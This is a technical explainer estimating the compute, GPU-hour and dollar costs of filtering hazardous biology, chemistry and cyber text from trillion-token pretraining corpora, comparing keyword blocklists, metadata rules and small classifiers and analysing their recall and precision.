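# The compute cost of filtering hazardous content from trillion-token training corpora

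## What is filtered and how the cost of a scan is counted

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen kinds of text from the corpus a language model first learns from, which is usually mostly web pages. Any large corpus is likely to contain some pages on how a virus becomes more transmissible, how a chemist makes a nerve agent or how an intruder gets into a network. A developer who doesn't want the model to learn these things can easily delete the pages before training, but finding them requires scanning the whole corpus. C4, a public collection of web text from 2019, holds 160 billion tokens (a token is the unit in which models read text, about three quarters of an English word). *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection from the company Essential AI, holds 24 trillion. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 5,700 years to read one trillion tokens, so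 a program has to do the scanning. The practical question is how much computation the program needs to search a trillion tokens for the small part that is dangerous.

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also screen what users type. Both measures leave the knowledge inside the model and try to stop it from coming out. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains and releases open models, starts its post *Deep Ignorance* from the observation that the steady supply of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, suggests this suppression is fragile. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind the post (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), cites several earlier results in which a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid the safeguards. A model that was never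 trained on the hazardous material can reveal much less of it, although it can still use such material when someone puts it into the prompt. Filtering therefore supplements refusals and screening but does not replace them.

### Documents, scores and errors

A filter keeps or removes whole documents. A document is one unit of the corpus, typically a single web page. A scan is one pass of a filter over the entire corpus. A keyword filter looks for listed terms in each document. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort texts into categories, gives each document a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer then picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. The share removed depends heavily on the threshold. With the same classifier, O'Brien and colleagues removed 2.02% of the documents in their final training phase at a threshold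 of 0.5 and 4.96% at 0.0105.

Suppose a corpus has one million documents and 1,000 of them are hazardous. The base rate, the fraction of all documents that are hazardous, is 0.1%. A filter flags 3,000 documents, and 900 of these are hazardous. Its recall, the fraction of hazardous documents that it flags, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Its precision, the fraction of flagged documents that are hazardous, is 900 out of 3,000, or 30%. If the developer raises the threshold so that the filter flags only 1,000 documents, of which 700 are hazardous, recall falls to 70% and precision rises to 70%.

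Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is 0.45 at the lower threshold and 0.70 at the higher one, yet a developer worried about weapons might well prefer the lower. In a million documents, the lower threshold catches 200 more hazardous ones but also removes 1,800 more harmless ones. F1 gives equal weight to missing a hazardous document and deleting a harmless one, but developers of filters for dangerous text seldom consider these errors equally bad.

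The low base rate also makes the filter's precision much lower on the corpus than it would be on most test sets. At the lower threshold, the filter wrongly deletes only 2,100 of the 999,000 harmless documents, about 0.2%, but harmless documents are so numerous that these mistakes make up 70% of what it deletes. Its precision is therefore 30%. Test sets rarely have such a low proportion of hazardous documents. In the one that O'Brien and colleagues built for their classifier, about 36% of the documents belong to the category they wanted to remove. On a test set with that proportion, the imaginary filter would have a precision above 99% with the same error rates. Recall does not depend on the base rate in this way, though it falls if the hazardous documents in the corpus look different from those in the test set.

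Nobody knows what fraction of web text is weapons-relevant. *Essential-Web v1.0* estimates that all of mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, the large public archive of web pages from which its dataset was drawn. The dangerous part of virology or chemistry is presumably much rarer, so the 0.1% in the example may be too high.

Researchers who publish their methods for filtering hazardous content mostly work with proxy knowledge, which is close to dangerous knowledge but is not dangerous itself and can be tested publicly. The usual benchmark for biology is WMDP-Bio, a set of roughly 1,200 multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and laboratory technique. EleutherAI explains that using a proxy lets researchers be fairly open about their data and results. Published recall figures therefore measure how much of the proxy content a filter catches.

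### From parameters to FLOPs

The work of reading text with a neural network is easy to estimate. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. With P parameters and D tokens, one reading of the text, which engineers call a forward pass, therefore takes about

**2 × P × D FLOPs,**

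where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A classifier that scores a document needs nothing more than a forward pass.

Training costs more per token. After each forward pass the computer works backwards through the network to find out how every parameter should change. This backward pass involves two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass, one for the signals that flow between layers and one for the parameters themselves, so it takes about 4PD. The total is about

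**6 × P × D FLOPs,**

the formula that O'Brien and colleagues take over from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues. (Their appendix gives the backward pass as 2PD, which would not add up to the 6PD they use.) Real runs can exceed it. Their own training runs used about 8.32PD, mainly because they saved memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again when needed. That trick costs up to one extra forward pass, which accounts for most of the difference.

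Dividing the two formulas gives the compute for a scan as a fraction of the compute for the training it precedes. If a classifier with p parameters scans the same D tokens on which a developer then trains a model with P parameters, the scan takes 2pD and the training 6PD, so the fraction is p/(3P). A classifier with 400 million parameters adds a little under 2% to the compute for training a model with 6.9 billion, and 0.2% for a model ten times as large. The fraction shrinks as the model grows, but the scan's absolute compute cost stays the same, which is what a group with a small budget has to consider.

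The formula leaves out two kinds of work. The first is comparing a document's tokens with one another, as the usual models do. This work grows faster than the document's length, so it adds little for pages of ordinary size but can add a lot for book-length documents. The second is keyword matching, which uses almost no floating-point arithmetic and runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). O'Brien and colleagues leave it out of their FLOP count because it takes so little compute compared with work on graphics processors.

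### From FLOPs to GPU-hours and dollars

Nobody rents FLOPs. Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, one graphics processor occupied for one hour, and the number of FLOPs that a customer gets out of that hour varies enormously. The Nvidia H100, a common choice for this kind of work, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that language models normally use. The fraction of the peak that a job achieves is its utilisation. Hence

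**GPU-hours = FLOPs ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600).**

Well-tuned training of large models uses roughly 40% of a chip's peak arithmetic rate. Small classifiers often use much less, partly because the processor sits idle while text loads from storage. When short documents share a batch with long ones, the program also pads the short ones with blanks, and the chip wastes work processing them. A small model may also require too little arithmetic at a time to keep a large chip busy.

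*Essential-Web v1.0* allows a rough check on how low utilisation can fall. Essential AI used a classifier of half a billion parameters to label all 24 trillion tokens, which by the formula takes 2.4 × 10²² FLOPs. The job occupied 512 AMD MI300X processors for about a week, or some 90,000 GPU-hours. Each chip therefore averaged about 74 trillion useful operations per second, or about 6% of its peak of around 1,300 trillion. The chips may have been busier than this suggests, because the classifier assigned labels in twelve categories to every document and the 2PD count leaves out whatever work went into producing them. A filter that gives a single score ought to achieve higher utilisation. Still, Essential AI had a large cluster and good reason to be efficient, so an academic group should test its classifier on a sample before planning on 40%.

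Converting GPU-hours to dollars requires a rental price, and those prices rose in 2026. H100 rents had increased by about 35% since January, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Dollar costs in older papers therefore tend to understate current costs. Prices also vary by provider, type of service and contract, as S&P Global Energy noted when it launched daily price assessments for GPU rental late in the year.

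EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two usable measures of H100 rental prices for mid-October 2026. An index of actual transactions at neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out GPUs, was $2.74 per GPU-hour. The preliminary median advertised rate, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. Some providers charge more. Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, raised its on-demand H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

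A university group that wants a few machines for a week or two has little bargaining power and will probably pay near the advertised rate, so the dollar figures below assume $3.50 per H100 GPU-hour. Costs would be a little over a fifth lower at the transaction price and nearly 30% higher at the Nebius rate. CPU time is much cheaper. Nebius's new rate for one virtual CPU is $0.015 an hour, excluding memory, so the price of one H100 hour there buys 300 CPU-hours. This price difference is the main reason so many pipelines start with keyword lists.

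### Building the filter and running it

The total cost of filtering includes building the filter as well as running it. The cost of building it does not depend on the size of the corpus. For a classifier, this covers labeling example documents as hazardous or harmless and training the classifier on them. The labels may come from experts or from a large language model that judges each document in a sample. Developers may also have a language model write extra examples where real ones are scarce. The compute needed to run the filter grows with every token scanned. A classifier with 400 million parameters uses 800 million FLOPs per token.

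Either building the classifier or running it can take most of the compute. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, labels, synthetic examples and classifier training together took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly 70% of all the compute used for filtering, because the classifier processed only a small share of a fairly small corpus. At 800 million FLOPs a token, the same compute would scan 230 billion tokens. If the classifier had processed a full trillion tokens, building it would have taken less than a fifth of the total.

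FLOP counts leave out the human labour of building a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues could start from more than 24,000 scientific papers that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had already marked as containing proxy knowledge. A group working on a hazard for which no such collection exists has to pay experts to make one or rely on a language model's judgement. Essential AI says that building a classifier for a specialised subject usually means repeatedly training it, running it, checking the output by hand and collecting better examples, a process it estimates takes weeks to months. Each repetition requires running the classifier again, so a group that used the full corpus every time would scan it several times instead of once. Working on a sample until the classifier is good enough avoids most of that extra computation.

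If the developer stores every document's score, it can change the threshold later by selecting again from the stored scores, without a new scan. Essential AI built its whole collection this way, storing labels with each document so that other people can select text with simple queries. Changing the classifier or the definition of hazardous content still requires scanning every document again.

### A reference job of one trillion tokens

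Compute costs are comparable only if they refer to the same amount of text. From here on, the reference job is one scan of one trillion tokens in about one billion documents, or 1,000 tokens per document. Real corpora come close to this ratio. *Essential-Web v1.0* has 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents, an average of about 1,020. The main training corpus of O'Brien and colleagues has 500 billion tokens in some 410 million documents, an average of about 1,220. The reference job fixes both numbers because a classifier's compute depends on the number of tokens, while some other compute costs depend on the number of documents. For instance, a general language model acting as judge has to be given its instructions with every document, however short.

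One trillion tokens is a moderate size. It is twice the corpus just mentioned and about a quarter of DCLM-baseline, a widely used public collection of 3.6 trillion tokens. A scan of *Essential-Web v1.0* would be 24 reference jobs. The running cost is proportional to the number of tokens, so the running cost for any corpus is that of the reference job multiplied by the corpus's size in trillions of tokens.

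For a classifier of 400 million parameters that reads every token, the formula gives 2 × (4 × 10⁸) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. This would take about 225 GPU-hours on H100s at peak speed, but no real job reaches that speed. The table shows the job at 40% utilisation and at 5%, which is slightly below the rough estimate of utilisation for Essential AI's scan.

| | 40% utilisation | 5% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
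| H100 GPU-hours | about 560 | about 4,500 |
| Cost at $3.50 per GPU-hour | about $2,000 | about $16,000 |
| Time on a machine with eight H100s | about 3 days | about 23 days |

The H100 prices above differ by at most a factor of 1.6, while the two columns differ by a factor of eight. A group that spends a few days on feeding documents to its classifier efficiently, for example by sorting them by length before batching, may therefore save far more than it would by finding cheaper GPUs. As a cross-check, Essential AI's 90,000 GPU-hours come to 3,750 per trillion tokens, which is in line with the right-hand column, though its classifier was slightly larger and its chip had a somewhat higher peak speed.

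The calculation assumes that the classifier reads each document to the end. A developer can save compute by giving it only the first 512 tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, this cuts the compute by at least about half, and by more if a few very long documents hold much of the text. But the filter then misses any hazardous content after the first 512 tokens, which may well include the methods section of a long scientific paper.

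The size of the filtering model affects compute more than any of the factors above. At equal utilisation, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 175 times as many GPU-hours as the 400-million-parameter classifier to scan the same trillion tokens, while a keyword list needs no GPU.

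## Keyword lists and other rules for biology, chemistry and cyber

A keyword filter consists of a list of terms, called a blocklist, and a rule for how many of those terms a document may contain before the filter flags it. A program can search a document for all the terms at once. The simplest program, which would search every document once for each term, would need six trillion searches for 6,000 terms and a billion documents, and another billion for every term added.

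### Matching thousands of terms in one pass

The standard method for matching a keyword list is the Aho-Corasick algorithm, which finds every occurrence of every term in one pass through the text. It first merges the terms into a tree in which terms that start with the same letters share a branch. As it scans, its position in the tree records the longest run of letters, ending at the current one, that matches the start of a term. If the next letter fits no branch, the algorithm follows a precomputed link to the next-longest such run and continues from there without going back in the text.

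*Engineering faster double-array Aho-Corasick automata* (Kanda, Akabe and Oda, 2022) gives an example with six terms (ab, b, bab, bac, db and dd) and the text "abacdd". After two letters the program has read "ab" and reports two matches, "ab" itself and the "b" at its end. The third letter is an a. No term begins with "aba", so the program drops the first letter and continues from "ba". The c completes "bac". No term begins with "bacd", so the program starts again from the next d, and the final d completes "dd". The number of steps is at most twice the number of letters in the text, however many terms the list contains.

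In practice, a longer list slows the program a little because a large tree no longer fits in the processor's small, fast memory. Kanda and colleagues searched one million English sentences in about 0.53 seconds with 1,000 terms, 0.6 seconds with 10,000 and 1.1 seconds with a million, so a list a thousand times longer only roughly doubled the time. Their tree for 10,000 English words used about 400 kilobytes. One for 6,000 longer scientific phrases might need a megabyte or so, which is still small enough to fit.

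Matching runs well on CPUs because each step is just a table lookup whose result determines the next step. The documents are independent, so any number of processors can split the work.

### What a keyword scan costs

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports times for about twenty analyses of C4, the web collection from 2019, on a rented machine with 224 CPUs at $9.46 an hour. The table scales some of these times to one trillion tokens. The paper's tokens are words and punctuation marks, which are slightly longer than a language model's tokens, so the figures are a little high for the reference job.

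| Analysis | Time on C4 | CPU-hours per trillion tokens | Cost per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting documents and tokens | 7 minutes | about 160 | about $7 |
| Finding e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses by pattern | 25 minutes | about 600 | about $25 |
| Matching a list of offensive terms | 3 hours 15 minutes | about 4,750 | about $200 |

Even the slowest of these costs about $200, a tenth of the roughly $2,000 for the cheapest classifier scan in the previous section, and it could probably be much cheaper. The first row shows that a program can read every document and split it into tokens for $7, so reading the files doesn't explain the $200. Matching doesn't explain it either. The number of steps that Kanda and colleagues report implies that their test text had between 55 and 105 million characters, so their program processed roughly 90 to 170 million characters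 a second. If it ran on one core, as is usual in such tests, it would need only 7 to 14 core-hours for a trillion tokens. The remaining time in the third row presumably comes from unoptimised code, which nobody has much reason to improve when a run costs $31.

A group that uses a good matching library should therefore expect to pay closer to $10 than $200 per trillion tokens. This is an estimate because O'Brien and colleagues don't report a separate time for their blocklist, and no one seems to have published a measured time for a hazard blocklist of that size.

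Storage can matter more than processors. At the size of C4's files, a trillion tokens take up about 5.5 terabytes, and a disk that delivers 500 megabytes a second needs three hours to read them. A university could manage this. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in twelve public pretraining corpora, researchers labelled more than 16 terabytes of compressed text with a Python program running on 20 processor cores.

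### How the Deep Ignorance blocklist was made

The best-documented blocklist for hazardous knowledge is in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues built it from the 15,231 hazard-related papers of the WMDP benchmark that fell into their training set. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B, a general language model from Meta, to extract from each paper scientific terms that would be rare outside the technical literature, leaving out words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common. The same model then judged each term separately for relevance to biological risk.

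In the last step, the researchers compared the hazard-related papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazard-related papers. They chose this cut-off by trying several on a separate set of papers. The final list had 6,178 terms. The published random sample of 100 terms includes names of viruses, immune-system proteins, cell lines, laboratory kits and methods.

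The 40% rule is fairly lenient. The WMDP collection contains 24,453 hazard-related papers and 66,360 general ones, so a term that appeared equally often in both kinds would have about 27% of its occurrences in the hazard-related papers. To reach 40%, a term has to be only about 1.8 times as common in the hazard-related papers as in the general ones. The rule also compares only labelled papers, so it doesn't measure how common a term is on ordinary web pages. That may be why the sample includes "bioinformatics", which appears in many course descriptions and job advertisements.

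Once the labelled papers exist, making such a list takes little computation. The FLOP tally in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't list the extraction separately, but we can estimate it roughly. Elazar and colleagues found an average of about 5,300 tokens per paper in a large collection of scientific articles. If the WMDP papers are similar, the 70-billion-parameter model processed some 80 million tokens, which takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. That is 8 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, which costs under $30. At 5% utilisation, the cost is a little over $200. The second round adds a short prompt for every candidate term.

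The filter flags a document only if it has at least two hits from the blocklist. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training corpus, or about 35 million web pages. In the corpus for the final training phase, which contains many more scientific papers, it flagged 9.36%.

### What the 98% recall figure measures

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list twice. The first test set contained 2,444 hazard-related papers not used to make the list, 7,338 rewritten versions of such papers, and about 12,900 harmless documents, mostly scientific. The list flagged 98.02% of the hazard-related documents (its recall). It also flagged about half of the harmless ones, so its precision was 58.28%. The second test added 7,664 web pages that Llama 3.3 had labelled, 1,027 of them as hazard-related. Precision fell to 44.02%, while recall rose slightly to 98.21%.

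That rise occurred because Llama 3.3 had labelled only web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. None of the added pages was one that the list had missed, so they could not lower the recall. Otherwise, web pages should be harder to catch than scientific papers because they are more varied. The arithmetic confirms this explanation, since counting all 1,027 hazard-related pages as hits and all 6,637 harmless ones as false alarms gives combined results of exactly 98.21% and 44.02%.

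The 98% therefore rests on the papers and their rewritten versions, and both are easy for this list to flag. The test papers come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms. A virology paper of several thousand words also has many more chances to use two of the 6,178 terms than a 200-word forum post. The rewritten versions are lectures, articles and exam questions that a smaller Llama model produced from the papers. The instructions for the lectures and articles required the model to keep all the technical terminology, so these are a weak test of whether the list can cope with looser language.

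The web pages are more informative about precision. Llama 3.3 labelled about 75,000 flagged pages, including those used for training, and classed only about 11% as hazard-related. If these pages are typical of what the list flags, its precision on the web is about 11%, much lower than either published figure. The true figure may be lower still, since the prompt included borderline cases in the hazard-related category. O'Brien and colleagues' second-stage classifier gave a similar result, keeping the hazard label for about one in nine flagged documents at a threshold of 0.5. The two estimates aren't independent, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

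Many of the false alarms are documents that mention the pandemic, such as a news item about oil prices during the Omicron wave and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled in March 2020. The instruction to leave out common pandemic words evidently did not work perfectly, since the published sample of terms includes the plural "coronaviruses". Most of the removed posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably false alarms too. One is about how to protect compiled C# code from reverse engineering.

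Despite the filter's low precision, when O'Brien and colleagues trained a model without any of the flagged documents, its average score on four general benchmarks fell by only half a percentage point. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell by 1.7 points. In their post on the work, they conclude that removing too little is a more common concern than removing too much.

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall on the real corpus, citing the difficulty of labelling large amounts of data. They point instead to the trained models. On a version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer choices from the model, the model trained without the flagged documents scored 24.4%, where chance is 25% and the unfiltered model scored 36.3%. This suggests that little proxy knowledge got through. However, on the multiple-choice questions that are hardest to guess, the filtered model still scored 35.4%,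 against 43.0% for the unfiltered model. A fair amount could therefore still have got through, unless the model was reasoning its way to answers from harmless biology.

The list passed about 375 million documents, and if 11% of those it flagged were hazard-related, it caught about four million. Its recall would then be 99% if one in 10,000 of the passed documents were hazard-related, 91% if one in 1,000 were, and only about 51% if one in 100 were. A random sample of 10,000 passed documents would be enough to tell these cases apart roughly. A 70-billion-parameter model could read that sample in one or two GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, which is little compute. But if the model wrongly flagged even one document in 1,000, the result would look the same as a recall of 91%. Experts would have to check the documents the model flagged, but there might be only a few dozen, and any group that relies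 on a blocklist could afford this.

### Chemistry and cyber

Virology suits keyword lists unusually well. Its vocabulary is large and precise, and people who aren't discussing biology rarely use it. The names of species, strains, genes and reagents appear in much the same form in papers worldwide. Chemistry and hacking each lack at least one of these advantages.

A chemical may have several systematic names, a common name, trade names, a laboratory or military code, and a registry number. Chemists also write molecules as strings of characters, and the most widely used notation allows many strings for the same molecule. This is hardly a problem for the matching program, because public databases list the synonyms, and the timings by Kanda and colleagues show that a list can grow to a million entries without taking much longer to run.

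Precision is harder to achieve because many substances that matter for chemical weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, so their names appear in safety sheets, customs tables and product catalogues. Searching for codes also produces accidental matches. When Elazar and colleagues searched for phone numbers by their format, they also matched article numbers and property references. A pattern for registry numbers would have the same problem, although these numbers end in a check digit that rules out about nine in ten random matches. A list of substances also misses pages that explain a technique, such as how to purify a product or scale up a reaction, without naming the dangerous compound.

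Offensive cyber text is probably the hardest of the three for a keyword list. Intruders and system administrators scan the same ports, write the same shell commands and talk about the same permissions. The 40% rule would remove most of this vocabulary from the list, because harmless documents use it far more often. The remaining terms would mainly be names of malicious programs, specialised tools and known vulnerabilities. But defenders write about these constantly in security advisories, patch notes and news reports, so filtering on the names would remove much of the text that teaches people to protect their systems. It would also miss a working attack program that has no comments and uses arbitrary variable names. The list would go out of date quickly because new vulnerabilities appear every day.

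Developers have published very few measurements of these difficulties. Anthropic has tried matching named entities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear text together, but there appear to be no public figures for the recall or compute use of a keyword filter that covers only chemistry or only cyber. The material for a first test on cyber does exist, because the WMDP benchmark comes with a collection of offensive security documents. O'Brien and colleagues used these documents as harmless examples when they trained their biology classifier, and somebody could repeat their procedure on the collection with a similar amount of compute.

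O'Brien and colleagues note that some developers report filtering their training data for safety, but that none describes its method or how much data it removes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific than most about what its developer filtered, listing duplicates, sexual content and personal data. It leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future filters.

### Translation, paraphrase and scanning errors

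A keyword list finds only the strings that are on it. C4 was built by removing pages that contained words from a list of offensive terms. Elazar and colleagues then searched it with a different list and flagged only 0.01% of documents, compared with 13.8% in OpenWebText, which had no such filter. A simple classifier still flagged 5.75% of C4. Some of these will be false alarms, since the classifier judged every sentence and one bad sentence was enough to flag the whole document. But the result is consistent with a list removing the listed words and leaving much of the offensive content expressed in other ways. The gaps can also be uneven. Only 47 mentions from one category of offensive terms remained in C4, compared with about 158,000 from another, which covers insults to minorities.

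Small differences in spelling can prevent a keyword from matching. The published sample of the biology blocklist contains "in situ hybridisation", with the British spelling, and "interleukin 1β", with a Greek letter. Unless the full list also has the other forms, or the program converts them, the scan will miss "in situ hybridization" and "interleukin 1 beta". A program can prevent such misses by putting everything in lower case, spelling out Greek letters and unifying British and American spellings before matching, which adds little compute to the scan.

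Text in other languages is a bigger gap. The main corpus in *Deep Ignorance* is English, so the problem hardly arose there, but many corpora are multilingual. Latin species names, gene symbols and product codes often stay the same in languages that use the Latin alphabet, so an English list would catch some virology in Spanish or German. It would catch much less in Russian or Chinese, where writers often transliterate or translate the names. A developer can have the list translated once for each language with barely any increase in matching time, but checking the translated terms takes people who know both the language and the subject.

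No such remedy exists for paraphrase. A person can avoid nearly every technical term by describing a procedure in everyday words, or by asking a language model to do so. Such pages may be rare on the web and less useful to a model than a scientific paper, but nobody seems to have measured either.

Keyword filters can also miss hazardous text in scanned documents, because the software that turns page images into text misreads letters and leaves hyphens where words broke across lines. If it gets 1% of characters wrong, independently of one another, a 15-character term comes through intact 86% of the time. A short page that mentions two such terms once each has a 74% chance of keeping both, so a filter that requires two hits would miss about a quarter of these pages. It would still flag a long paper that uses dozens of listed terms almost every time. At an error rate of 5%, which is plausible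 for old or badly copied pages, each term has only a 46% chance of coming through intact, and the filter would miss nearly four out of five of the short pages. No one appears to have published recall figures for a hazard filter on scanned text, so these calculations only illustrate how quickly the losses can grow.

### Filtering by metadata

The rule that takes the least compute checks a document's metadata, such as its web address, journal or subject code, instead of its text. This works best for collections in which experts have already labelled every entry. Biological databases are the clearest example.

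Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, applied such a rule to ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences as language models learn from text. Each of the roughly 50 million sequences in their corpus carries an identifier for the organism it comes from. To remove the proteins of all viruses, a program only has to check whether the identifier belongs to the virus branch of a public family tree of organisms. For a corpus of this size, that takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The researchers made several versions of the rule, from narrow to broad.

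| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins from all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins from all viruses, and close relatives of these proteins in other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

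The broadest version also removes proteins of bacteria, animals and plants that closely resemble viral ones but aren't labeled as viral. Maiwald and colleagues compared every viral sequence with the whole corpus and removed anything that was at least 30% identical to a viral sequence over most of its length. This added 1.9 million sequences to the 435,000 already identified from labels.

Even well-kept labels needed correcting by hand. For a narrower category, viruses on official control lists, the program failed to match nine entries to the family tree and matched one wrongly. Three viruses that cause disease in people had no human host on record in the database the researchers used. A web corpus has no comparable labels, and errors there would be far harder to notice.

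In the largest model, with three billion parameters, filtering out all viral proteins clearly worsened predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins but did not change the same predictions for other proteins. In a model with 650 million parameters, the damage was mostly limited to the virus families that the filter had removed. A family with a missing or wrong label would therefore stay in the corpus, and the model would learn it about as well as it would without filtering. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but increased the model's prediction error on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times as much, so most of the benefit came from a very small and precise removal. However, further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, so a determined user could undo the filtering.

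Developers of other biological models use the same kind of rule. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells, and that the data for the protein model ESM3-open leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

For web text, the most widely available label is the page's address. Elazar and colleagues counted the pages from every site in C4 in under six minutes, which works out to about $6 per trillion tokens. A rule based on addresses could remove a few specialist sites, but C4 is spread over so many sites that even the largest contributes less than 0.05% of the text. Metadata is more useful for the scientific papers that developers deliberately add to a corpus. Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed from their final training phase were papers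 from a single academic source, and journals and medical databases already sort such papers by subject. A rule that dropped virology papers by subject code would cost almost nothing, though it would miss copies posted on other websites.

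## Small classifiers that read every document

A blocklist treats "coronaviruses" the same way in a laboratory protocol and in a notice about a cancelled basketball tournament. A classifier can learn the difference from examples because it weighs all the words in a document together. Small classifiers range from lists of word weights to neural networks of about 400 million parameters, and all of them need little enough compute to run on every document.

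### Word-count models and fastText

The simplest classifier has one weight for each term in its vocabulary. To score a document, a program counts how often each term appears, multiplies each count by the term's weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training raises the weights of terms that are more common in the hazardous examples and lowers the others.

Scoring a document with a small classifier takes almost no arithmetic. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a study of fake-news detection, reports timings for small classifiers with a vocabulary of 50,000 terms. An average article contained 190 of these terms, so scoring it took about 380 FLOPs. A single CPU processed 3,002 articles a second. At that speed, a billion articles would take about 93 CPU-hours and cost less than $2 at the Nebius rate of $0.015 per CPU-hour, though longer documents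 would take more time.

Counting single words loses their order, so "cell culture" and "youth culture" both add one to the count for "culture". fastText, a free program from Facebook's research laboratory, recovers some of the order by also using every run of two or three neighbouring words. It has a large table with a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, for each word and run. To score a document, it looks up the vectors for all the document's words and runs, averages them, and applies a linear formula to the average. Training adjusts the table and the formula together.

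There are far too many phrases for each to have its own row in the table, so fastText uses a hash function, a fixed rule that assigns every phrase to one of a set number of rows. Unrelated phrases end up sharing a row. For its mathematics and web-code classifiers, *Essential-Web v1.0* used a million rows of 128 numbers each and phrases of up to four words. The rows for phrases alone have 128 million parameters, as many as a small neural network. The 2 × P × D formula would therefore give 256 million FLOPs per token, but each token requires only about four lookups and some 500 additions. The formula overestimates the compute because it assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, while fastText uses only the rows it looks up.

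*Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful timing of fastText on a large corpus. Its classifier was trained on 600,000 documents to recognise high-quality text. It represents each word, and each phrase of up to three words, as a vector of 256 numbers, so it needs about 770 additions per token. The paper reports that a machine with 80 CPUs can scan 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours, which is about 5,300 CPU-hours, or $80, per trillion tokens.

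Each CPU in this calculation processes about 52,000 tokens a second, which takes some 40 million additions. A modern processor core can do billions a second, so most of the time must go into cleaning the text, splitting it into tokens and fetching table rows from memory. Careful programming could probably reduce that time. *FLUX* (2026) reports 301 CPU-hours per terabyte for all the filters of FineWeb, a large public web dataset, and 47 for its own filters. The FineWeb filters include a fastText model that identifies English. If a terabyte holds as much text as a terabyte of C4, these figures correspond to about 1,650 and 260 CPU-hours per trillion tokens.

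fastText is weaker on text whose meaning depends on more than a few neighbouring words. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a fastText quality filter misjudged some documents in unexpected ways and attributed this partly to the model's small capacity. For hazardous content, the difficult cases are likely to be pages that use the same phrases for different purposes, such as a protocol and a safety bulletin that warns against it.

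Word-count models also depend heavily on their training examples. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, the word-count model failed when the test articles covered different topics from the training articles, though it still outperformed a small neural network on that test. A hazard classifier trained only on virology papers could similarly fail on forum posts.

### Encoders with a scoring head

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into vectors that reflect its meaning. Most encoders used for classification descend from BERT, which Google released in 2018. The encoder looks up a vector for each token, then passes these vectors through a dozen or more layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens around it. After a few layers, the vector for "culture" on a page about cells differs from the one on a page about teenagers, even if the words that reveal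 the topic are several sentences away. Finally, a linear formula called the scoring head converts one vector that represents the whole text into a score.

In the smaller version of BERT, the encoder has 110 million parameters and turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers. The head, which converts that vector into a score, has only 769 parameters, so nearly all the computation is in the encoder. The classifier needs only one forward pass per text because it outputs the score directly, whereas Essential AI's half-billion-parameter labeller needs more than one because it writes out an answer.

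Linear classifiers can be much more accurate when they use an encoder's vectors instead of word counts. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, trained both kinds on about 200 examples for each of five tasks. On news topics, the word-count classifier was right 65% of the time and the encoder-based one 83%. On film reviews, the figures were 59% and 79%. The gap would probably be smaller with hundreds of thousands of examples, because a word-count model has to learn from its training examples what an encoder has already learned about words.

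*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced the ModernBERT encoders, reports the speeds in the table, measured on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Equal-length texts have 512 tokens each, and mixed-length texts average 256. The FLOPs are twice the parameter count, and the last column applies the mixed-length speed to a trillion tokens.

| Encoder | Parameters | FLOPs per token | Tokens per second, equal lengths | Tokens per second, mixed lengths | GPU-hours per trillion tokens |
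|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 220 million | 180,400 | 90,200 | about 3,080 |
| ModernBERT-base | 149 million | 298 million | 148,100 | 147,300 | about 1,890 |
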